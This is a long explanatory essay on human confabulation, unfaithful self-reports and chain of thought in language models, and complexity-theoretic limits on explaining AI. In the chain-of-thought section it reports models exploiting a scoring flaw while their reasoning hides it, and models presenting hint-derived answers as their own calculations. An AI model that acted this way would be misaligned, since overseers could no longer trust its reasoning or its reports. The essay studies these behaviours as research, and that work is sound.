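Many chick sexers admit that they don't know how they tell males from females. In other situations, people readily and sincerely give reasons that don't match the real causes of what they did, which psychologists call confabulation. Language models also misdescribe how they reached their answers. Both kinds of mistake appear in arguments that part of a competence can't be explained, so it matters how common they are and how researchers detect them.

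### Experiments in which the researchers knew the cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that position had affected their choice.

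In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically thought of this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first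 shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

People can also report an influence that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the passage more moving. Students who hadn't read the description predicted the same effect.

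This last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people infer a plausible cause of their behaviour from general beliefs an outsider would share, rather than observing the real cause. On this view, people are right about their reasons only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports. They acknowledged that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies couldn't show that people are never accurate. In the word-pair study, the researchers also couldn't tell which students the pairs had influenced. If the pairs raised the share of students who said Tide from 10% to 20%, about half of those who said it would have said it anyway, and "My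 mother uses Tide" may have been their true reason.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga could identify the cause of a single action because he worked with patients in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech. It also processes what is seen on the right and controls the right hand, while the right half does the same for the left.

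In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux briefly showed one of these patients a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, which the talking half of his brain had not seen. When Gazzaniga asked him about his choices, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

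Few people have had this operation, and it cuts off information that the speaking half of the brain would normally receive. The case shows that a person can give a fluent but false reason when the true one is missing. It doesn't show how often this happens in an intact brain.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 ordinary people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

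Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even when it included cases where participants said later that they had noticed something. They did not notice more often when the two faces looked less alike. Raters who didn't know which trials were switched found the explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of unswitched ones.

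Some participants praised a feature that only the switched face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. That feature can't have been the reason for their choice, though nobody knows what the real reason was. Others still had some memory of their real choice, because they gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked. For example, they held a photograph of a solemn woman but said she was smiling.

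The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that a confident, detailed explanation can be false and still sound just like a true one, so an interviewer can't tell them apart by listening. Johansson and colleagues also mention a more radical reading, on which confabulation is normal and truthful reporting is what needs proof. The experiment doesn't support this reading, since people might give true reasons when nobody has swapped the photographs.

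### What the critics dispute

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, argued from 1980 onwards that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask and when. People who think aloud while they multiply 24 by 36 can report the intermediate results because these are already in their attention, and Ericsson and Simon considered such reports good data. People who explain afterwards why they did something rely on memory, and they can only guess at a cause they never attended to. This accounts for many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected, but it doesn't imply that every report is a guess. It also means that thinking aloud won't reveal a cause that the person never attended to.

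Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, go further and find little convincing evidence that unconscious factors influence decisions at all. They argue that any test of awareness should be free of irrelevant influences such as embarrassment, cover what guided the decision, take place during the decision or straight after it, and give people the best possible chance to remember.

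Newell and Shanks think the stockings study fails because it asked about the wrong thing. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. Since the pairs are identical, she will end up with the last one. She would be right to say that she judged the pairs by quality and that position was not part of her rule. They compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, without being unconsciously influenced by the fact that it was Thursday.

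The shopper may have described her rule correctly, as this reply suggests, but she was still wrong to think that one pair was better than the others. An outsider who knew about the effect of position could have predicted her choice better than she could. And nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way, so the rule is a guess about their reasons. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness have weakened much of the evidence, but they think Newell and Shanks understate what remains. They also argue that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people sometimes use information they can't report.

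Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the switched-photograph experiment (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013) but helped participants recall one of their three switched choices. The experimenter returned the photograph face down, and an interviewer guided the participant back to the moment of choosing, asked what they had seen, heard and felt, and steered them away from general justifications. With this help, participants detected the switch 80% of the time. Without it, they detected it about as rarely as Johansson's participants did.

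Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with skilled guidance. Their result is better evidence about memory than about reasons, because the interview gave people time to recall the face they had chosen before they saw the other one. That would help them notice a switch even if everything they said about their reasons was wrong.

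### How well people know their own priorities

The best evidence that people often do know their reasons comes from choices between options with many attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and calculated the correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

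The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Before seeing these results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes. Senior professors were furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average.

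Morris and colleagues showed other people the choices and paid them for accuracy. These observers' reports had an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. If Nisbett and Wilson were right that people know their reasons only as an outsider would, the observers should have done equally well. The choosers' advantage seems to come from real, though partial, introspection. General beliefs about people like themselves probably don't explain it, since observers who resembled the chooser in age, background and other ways did no better than other observers.

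People were worse at reporting how they had turned the weights into a decision, for example whether they had added everything up or taken a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% named the right method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

These results are compatible with the stockings study because the two studies tested different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and listed the attributes for them. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would not think of. People seem to know quite well how much they care about size or traffic, but much less about how something they never considered affects them. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes to test whether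 training people's attention could help them report more. For example, people tend to like familiar things more, without reporting that familiarity affected them. If they began to report it after such training, that would mean they could have noticed the influence all along.

### How Claude explained its addition

Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers could trace part of the computation, so they knew more about the real cause than Nisbett and Wilson did in their studies. The model had estimated that the sum was near 92, and it got the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

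The researchers think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which people wrote about the schoolbook method. Training also taught it to add, but didn't require its method to match its explanation. Claude might also have taken the question "how did you get that?" as a request for a good way to get the answer, as people often do when they justify a choice instead of describing how they made it. Either way, its account would describe its computation poorly.

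The researchers' account led to a discovery that Claude's could not have. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 also became active in lists of academic references, where nobody had asked for a sum. In one case, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and it was in effect adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 to a 9, its prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

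### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Claude explained its addition after doing it, but many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The model reads the text as it continues, so the text can form part of the computation, much as working on scrap paper does for a person. A chain of thought could therefore be much more reliable than an explanation given afterwards.

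*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews tests of this idea. In one, researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice examples to bias models towards a particular answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often gave that answer and wrote detailed reasons for it, but never mentioned the order. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. Like the shoppers, they gave reasons based on the merits of the options when position had influenced their choice.

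Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the accompanying data. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, they trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

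Researchers can establish the cause of a single answer more firmly with models than with people. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times with and without a hint, whereas a student who has already named a detergent can't repeat the test afresh. This largely removes the problem in the word-pair experiment, where nobody could tell which students the pairs had influenced.

Anthropic's researchers traced what happens inside a model that follows a user's hint. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Its written steps then presented 0.8 as the cosine, as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning ended at the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root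 of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and a wrong suggestion didn't change its final answer.

Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasons without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a finding by Arcuschin and colleagues that leading models may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one chain of thought must then argue for a false answer, and something other than the facts probably determined that answer. *Would this change your answer?* also reports cases in which the written reasoning contains no false claim but omits an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't predict from it what the model would do.

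### When the written reasoning does the work

A model needs its chain of thought for some tasks and not for others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a way to tell the difference by inserting an error into the reasoning and checking whether it affects what the model writes next. If it does, the reasoning is part of the computation, but if the model reaches the same answer regardless, the answer didn't depend on the reasoning. The study found that how much a model relies on its reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task.

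This fits earlier findings, summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do a task well, just as a person needs paper for long division but not for adding 6 and 9. The paper also cites contrary evidence that larger models may be less faithful, and that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. It compares how important each step looks with how much it affects the answer, and warns against confusing the two.

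Some dangerous plans would probably be hard enough to need written reasoning, which helps safety. But a task that is hard for one model may be easy for its successor, which could then do it without writing anything revealing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* also reports that, on some mathematics problems, models make a mistake in the text and correct it without writing the correction, so the written reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is right.

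Training can make models more open about what influenced them. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training reward intended to do this. In one example, seven models were asked to continue a number sequence. All seven gave the correct answer, 1, without a hint, but switched to 0 when a hint gave that answer. The model trained with the new reward wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer", so a reader can see that its answer is unreliable. But the answer was still wrong, so developers need to notice such admissions and act on them. It is unclear whether a model trained to admit to using hints would be equally open about other influences.

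### Models that describe themselves

*Worth the Weight* tested models much as Morris and colleagues had tested people. Models and 436 people chose between homes with six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices less well than people's reports matched theirs, but three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people. Models have improved at this quickly, but an accurate report need not come from introspection, because a model with ordinary preferences could do well by describing what most people want in a home.

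*Self-Interpretability* (2025) deals with this problem by giving models new preferences. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to give particular weights to the factors in a decision, and checked from the models' choices that the training had worked. When asked, the trained models reported weights that correlated with the ones they were using. The original models' guesses had almost no correlation with these weights, so general knowledge about preferences can't explain the result. Training the models on examples of correct reports made their reports more accurate.

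In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own workings, using tens of thousands of example explanations produced with existing interpretability methods. The examples covered what a model's features represent, how its activations affect one another and which words in a prompt influenced the output. The trained models could explain some new cases too. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other was much more capable. This suggests that models have some privileged access to their own workings, the same kind of advantage that people had over paid observers in the study by Morris and colleagues.

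In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe how further training has changed it. They trained the add-on on many models, each altered in a known way. In early tests, models with the add-on could report behaviours the researchers had hidden in them. A tool like this could help anyone who suspects that a developer or an attacker has tampered with a model.

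In all this work, researchers need to know the right answer before they can teach a model to give it. Li and colleagues got their answers from interpretability methods, so their models may also learn those methods' mistakes. Goel and colleagues knew the answers because they had planted the hidden behaviours themselves. A model that reports planted behaviours correctly may still fail to report one that arose by accident in training, and developers would have no known answer to check its report against. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the survey by Barez and colleagues, therefore treats validating models' reports about themselves as a separate problem.

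### Why a false report is not a missing explanation

To say that a report is false, researchers need some evidence of the truth. Nisbett and Wilson could say that the shoppers were wrong only because they had found that position affected the shoppers' choices, and Anthropic's researchers could say that Claude was wrong only because they had traced how it added numbers. In both experiments, researchers discovered causes that the person or model had failed to report. Like the cases of tacit skill, these experiments give no reason to think that outside methods must fail.

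But finding one influence on a choice or an answer is much less than explaining the competence that produced it. Nisbett and Wilson showed that position affected which stockings people chose, but critics still disagree about how. Chen and colleagues showed that a hint changed a model's answer, but not what the model did with the hint. In the choice-blindness experiment, the researchers could rule out one reason but never learned the real one. Researchers traced the computation itself only in the arithmetic cases, and only partly. Anthropic's researchers chose examples on which their method had worked, and say that it often gives no satisfactory account.

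Most of these experiments were also easier than the problem developers face, because the researchers had planted the cause or had a good idea of what to look for. *Would this change your answer?* comes closer to ordinary use. It tests an explanation by changing the circumstances the explanation mentions and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. This can expose a false explanation without access to the model's internals, provided that someone thinks of the right change. In the same study, interpretability tools gave no improvement on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. For now, developers who distrust a model's stated reasons can't assume that examining its internals will give them better ones.

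## Whether a capable model has a short description

Tacit skills and false reports show only that whoever has a competence can't always explain it. A stronger claim is that nobody could explain a large model, because no description of it is much shorter than the model itself. This claim is about Kolmogorov complexity, and some researchers now use theorems on the subject to argue that explanations of AI must be either long or inaccurate.

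### Most functions have no short program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a programmer can always attach a translator from one language to another. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. It is at most the length of any working program, but failing to find a shorter program doesn't prove that none exists.

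A function that takes five bits can receive 2^5 = 32 different inputs. If it answers yes or no to each, there are 2^32 possible functions, or about 4.3 billion. A 32-bit table can describe any of them, and some also have a simple rule, such as answering yes to odd numbers. But only 2^22 − 1 programs, or about 4.2 million, are shorter than 22 bits, and each computes at most one function, so at most about one function in 1,024 has a program that short.

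The same counting works for tables of any size. Fewer than one function in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than its table. The table for a function with a 20-bit input has about a million entries, so a saving of 20 bits is negligible, and for nearly every such function the table is effectively the shortest description.

This argument is about functions picked at random. It doesn't show that any particular function is incompressible, and developers don't pick AI models at random.

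### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of a model as a simpler function that approximates it. By Rao's complexity gap theorem, if the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a small constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's program would also compute the model, and the model's complexity could not be higher than the explanation's.

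The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't limit how rarely a shorter description can disagree with the model. For example, a model might answer yes to one randomly chosen 1,000-bit password and no to every other 1,000-bit input. An exact description has to include the password, so it needs about 1,000 bits. The description "it always answers no" is much shorter and is wrong about only one of the 2^1000 possible inputs.

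That explanation would still be disastrous if an attacker had planted the password, so the theorem gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about rare cases. But "it answers no unless the input is a secret password" is also short, and it warns people of the danger. That description isn't an explanation in Rao's sense, because nobody could use it to calculate the model's answer to every input. So people can learn what they need to know about a model without being able to reproduce it.

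Rao also shows that explaining a model near one input can take a much shorter description than explaining it everywhere. Suppose a model takes several numbers between 0 and 1, its output changes by at most 10 for each unit of distance between inputs, and an error of 1 is acceptable. One way to explain it everywhere is to divide the inputs into small cells and list one output for each. Rao's formula gives 64 cells for two input numbers and about 1.1 trillion for ten. A single number, the model's output at one input, is enough to explain the model within a distance of 0.1 from that input.

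The proof is sound for small neighbourhoods like this one. For larger ones, Rao argues that the explanation grows only slowly, but doesn't count the bits needed to store a separate output for each small region. The trillion cells are also an upper bound, because a model that follows a simple formula has a short explanation however many inputs it takes. And the smoothness assumption doesn't fit language well, because adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse the right answer.

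Even so, an explanation never has to get longer when it has to be right about fewer inputs. Anthropic's researchers could explain how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" without explaining what it would do with any other prompt.

### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation with how well the model performs. They consider completely faithful explanations, meaning texts from which a fixed computer program could calculate the probability of every possible output. For any prompt *x* and answer *y*, they prove that

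−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log₂(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

- *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the answer, so the first term is the model's prediction loss, or how surprising the answer is to it, in bits.
- *e* is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to *x*, |*e*| is its length in characters, and *L* is the largest number of bits that a character takes.
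- *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the prompt.
- *c* is a constant that is the same for every model.

The inequality also holds on average over all the prompts and answers in the environment where people use the model.

The inequality holds because anyone with the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use a standard coding method to encode the answer in about as many bits as the prediction loss. The explanation and the code form a program that produces the answer, so together they are at least as long as the shortest such program. The logarithm on the left accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

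Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all be true: the environment is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. They think developers should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

### How much the inequality demands

For a single answer, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than the answer itself, even if the model predicts the answer perfectly. A program can always just print the answer, so *C*(*y*|*x*) can't be much more than the answer's length in bits. Suzuki and Wang use figures of 4.6 characters per English word and 7 bits per character. With a space after each word, a 300-word answer has 1,680 characters, or 11,760 bits, and a person can read it in about 75 seconds.

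An explanation of the whole model has to be long enough to cover the most demanding answer, but this doesn't add much to the required length. A 100,000-word book takes about 3.9 million bits, while a trillion weights at 8 bits each take 8 trillion bits.

The constant *c* weakens the result further, because an explanation can be short if its reader already knows a lot. The constant is negative and includes three times the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If the explanation is in ordinary English, this program has to interpret English well enough to turn it into exact probabilities, so it might be as long as a language model. The inequality would then impose no requirement for a 300-word answer.

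The inequality requires a longer explanation when applied to many questions together, with a million prompts treated as one long prompt. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that specifying the year an institution was founded takes about nine bits, because about 500 years are plausible. If a model can correctly give the founding years of a million institutions, and those years can't be inferred from anything else, a completely faithful explanation needs about 9 million bits for them, less the constant, and with enough facts the total exceeds any constant.

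By contrast, random outputs don't increase the required length of an explanation. Suppose a user asks a model to simulate 1,000 coin flips. A good model gives each possible sequence a probability of 1 in 2^1000, so the prediction loss is 1,000 bits. The shortest program for a typical sequence also takes about 1,000 bits, so the loss alone satisfies the inequality. "It flips a fair coin 1,000 times" can be a complete explanation even though nobody can predict the result. Suzuki and Wang make the more general point that their inequality would imply nothing about the length of explanations if they measured the environment's complexity by how random its answers are.

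The inequality therefore requires a long explanation only when answers are both complex and predictable. Suzuki and Wang give the example of an environment where the only correct answer is a long string with no pattern. A model that always gives this answer has memorised it, and a faithful explanation has to include it.

Difficult reasoning can have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the measure ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, although it would never finish in practice. The best move in any position therefore has low complexity, and the inequality doesn't require a long explanation for a model that finds it. The same is true of a mathematical proof that a short program could eventually find by trying every possible proof in order. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they left out running time and suggest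 studying it next.

They also admit that nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is. They think no short program could write as well as a large language model because none did before large models arrived. This argument has the same weakness as Hinton's remark about pedestrians, since nobody has shown that such a program is impossible.

### Why a trained model is not like a random function

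A random function almost certainly has no short explanation, even an approximate one. Rao's reasoning implies that if a random yes-or-no function takes many bits as input, any explanation a tenth as long as the table of its outputs will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. If a capable model were like this, a much shorter description of it would not be accurate.

But developers produce a model by running a program. The training code, the data and the seed (a number that fixes the random choices made during training) specify every weight, if the computers do the arithmetic in the same order each time. The model's complexity therefore can't be much greater than the combined length of the code, data and seed.

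Some networks have a short description in the form of the code that trains them. At 32 bits each, the 200,000 weights of the clock-arithmetic network take up about 800 kilobytes, but a few pages of code can generate its data, train it and reproduce all the weights exactly. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so a fully repeatable version of its training would need only the rules of the game, the code and a seed, probably a few thousand lines in total. Superhuman skill at chess can therefore have a short description in the mathematical sense.

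The training code is a short description of AlphaZero, but few people would call it an explanation. A grandmaster who read the code would not learn why AlphaZero moved its bishop, and would have to repeat the training to get the network. Wolfram describes this problem, in which a process has a short description but its result can be found only by running it.

The argument is less conclusive for language models, because their training data can take up more space than their weights. It still shows that a language model's behaviour comes from a process people control and from text they can read.

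### Why a telephone directory is not mysterious

Something can have no short description and still be easy to use, as the telephone directory shows. In a directory with a million seven-digit numbers, the numbers alone take up about 23 million bits, or nearly 3 megabytes. If the phone company assigned them at random, nobody could shorten the list by much.

People can still use it because its entries are separate and in alphabetical order. A million logic gates wired together at random would be just as hard to compress, but changing one gate could affect every output, and nobody could look up the answer to a question. So whether people can understand an incompressible model also depends on whether its contents are separate, like the entries, or interdependent, like the gates. The edits that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome suggest that some facts in language models are fairly, but not perfectly,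 separate.

A long explanation could therefore be useful if people could search it. The features that sparse autoencoders find might serve as its entries, if each label accurately describes its feature.

### Why safety does not require an exact copy

Rao's theorem and Suzuki and Wang's inequality concern explanations that reproduce a model's behaviour exactly, but a safety decision usually depends on a few properties of that behaviour. Suppose a program looks up a dose in a table of a billion arbitrary numbers, and its last line reduces any dose above 100 milligrams to 100. Nobody can summarise the table, but the last line is enough to prove that the program never recommends more than 100 milligrams.

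Not every important property has such a short proof. To show that the program never recommends more than 50 milligrams to a child, someone might have to check every entry for children. Language models have no last line that guarantees honesty, and honesty is hard to define precisely enough to prove anything about it. Because some properties have short proofs, researchers have a reason to look for them, but they may not find one for the property they care about.

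Rao argues that no regulator can pursue three things at once: unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible errors in those explanations. This is a fair warning against a law that requires a short and perfect explanation of any model a company might build, but it isn't a reason to reject a law that requires evidence about particular dangers.

### Whether a smaller model would already have replaced it

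Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that if a paragraph could fully describe an advanced model, a far smaller model would probably have been enough. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers have good reason to look for them. If developers still need huge models, that might be evidence that the models' abilities have no short description.

Some of a model's size is unnecessary. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and users can round it to 4 bits (quantisation), which cuts the file to a quarter of its size. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which can only be memorised, and estimated that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. A 16-bit weight therefore takes up more than four times the space needed for the information it can hold. But a trillion weights could still hold 3.6 trillion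 bits, or 450 gigabytes.

Better training has reduced the number of weights that a given score requires. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures this with capability density, which is the estimated number of weights a reference model would need to match a model's test scores, divided by the model's actual number of weights. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion weights released in February 2024 matched or beat one with 7 billion released in September 2023.

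The trend has continued since then for models that people run at home. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the score of open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months on a MacBook Pro. It lists Gemma 4 26B, which takes up 14 gigabytes with 4-bit weights, at 31 points, and the older GLM-4.5-Air, which takes up 57 gigabytes, at 23.

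Smaller models keep replacing larger ones, and developers have repeatedly found that they could reach the same performance with far fewer weights. This undermines the argument from size. When a large model is new, nobody has yet built the smaller model that will later match it, so the lack of a smaller model today is poor evidence that none is possible.

Researchers usually find that a smaller model can have the same skill by training new models rather than by compressing old ones. Common compression methods include pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Xiao and colleagues found that compressed models were usually less capable for their size than the originals. So even if a skill has a shorter description, it may be hard to extract that description from a model that has the skill.

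### What shrinks and what does not

More recent figures from Li suggest that skills can be compressed much more easily than facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, asking, for example, when a little-known museum was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on. Li then compared the results with published scores on other tests, and estimated how much scores rose each month among open models of the same size.

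| Test | What it mostly measures | Models compared | Gain per month at a fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about advanced science | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |

At that rate, models of a given size would gain about 24 points on GPQA Diamond in a year. But newer models were hardly better at recalling obscure facts than older models of the same size. In a fit to 100 models, recall of these facts improved by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The trend in capability density would have implied 1.29 points a month. Recall did improve with size, by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in weights.

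These results fit the directory comparison. Many of a large model's weights seem to store separate facts that can't be derived from anything else, while the methods it uses to reason can fit into fewer and fewer weights. For some mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word, the total number of weights predicted factual knowledge better than the number active at a time, as one would expect if the facts are spread across all the weights.

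Li's method probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which biases the results towards a close link between size and knowledge. Models that refuse to answer when unsure also look less knowledgeable than they are. Part of the gain on reasoning tests may come from training on similar questions, which would raise scores without making a model's general ability any more compact. But SimpleQA, which other researchers wrote, shows almost the same flat trend as Li's questions, though for only ten models.

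A smaller model with the same score is also not a description of the larger one, because the two may get different questions wrong and behave very differently in situations the test doesn't cover. Capability density shows that a level of competence can have a shorter description, but not that a particular model's whole behaviour can. A developer who wants to know whether a large model has a hidden objective can't find out by studying a small one that reasons equally well.

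The small model is not easy to read either. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits in a year. At that rate, it would take seven years to read the list of numbers that makes up a model with 7 billion 4-bit weights.

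## How much of real models has been explained so far

Nobody can give a single percentage for how much of a large model has been explained, because each method measures something different. Some researchers replace part of a model with their description of it and measure how much worse the model performs. Others count the prompts they can trace or the neurons they can label. If the unexplained part keeps shrinking as methods improve, the idea that some of a model's competence can never be explained becomes harder to defend.

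### What a sparse autoencoder loses

A neuron is one unit of a network, and its activation is one number. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list in two steps:

1. It multiplies the list by a grid of trained weights to get a much longer list of feature values, and sets all but a few of them to zero.
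2. Each feature has its own direction, which is a list as long as the original. The autoencoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by that feature's value and adds up the results.

Training adjusts both steps so that the sum comes as close as possible to the original activations while using few features. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. One early study broke the activity of 512 neurons in a very small model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

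The sum of the features never exactly matches the model's original activations. To find out how much the difference matters, researchers replace the activations with the sum and run the rest of the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Each doubling of computing power improves predictions only slightly, so this drop is smaller than it may sound. But the last nine-tenths of the computing power accounts for much of the difference between a leading model and a weaker one.

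In 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark tested whether an autoencoder's errors are just rare features that a larger autoencoder would find. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. A simple linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations, and the other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features. Wes Gurnee found in the same year that the errors also affect things the model relies on. In GPT-2, an early language model, replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's output changed the predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as a random change of the same size.

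Some of what these autoencoders miss may therefore have a form other than a list of features. The clock-arithmetic network, for example, stores each number as a position on a circle. One angle describes that position exactly, but an autoencoder describes it with a few features from a list. It would need many features to cover the circle, and would still be slightly off for positions between them. This is a limit of the method, and a different kind of description could avoid it.

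### How often circuit tracing gives an answer

Features show what a model represents at one point. To describe a circuit, researchers also have to say how each part affects the next.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced circuits by building a replacement for part of the model. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate what each layer's neurons compute, using features in place of the neurons. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and removed the weak connections. This is how they found the two paths Claude uses for addition.

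In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers could make the outputs match for a single prompt, but only by adding the replacement's errors to the graph as unexplained items. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Their graphs can therefore show what information moved from one token to another, but often not why the model attended to the earlier token.

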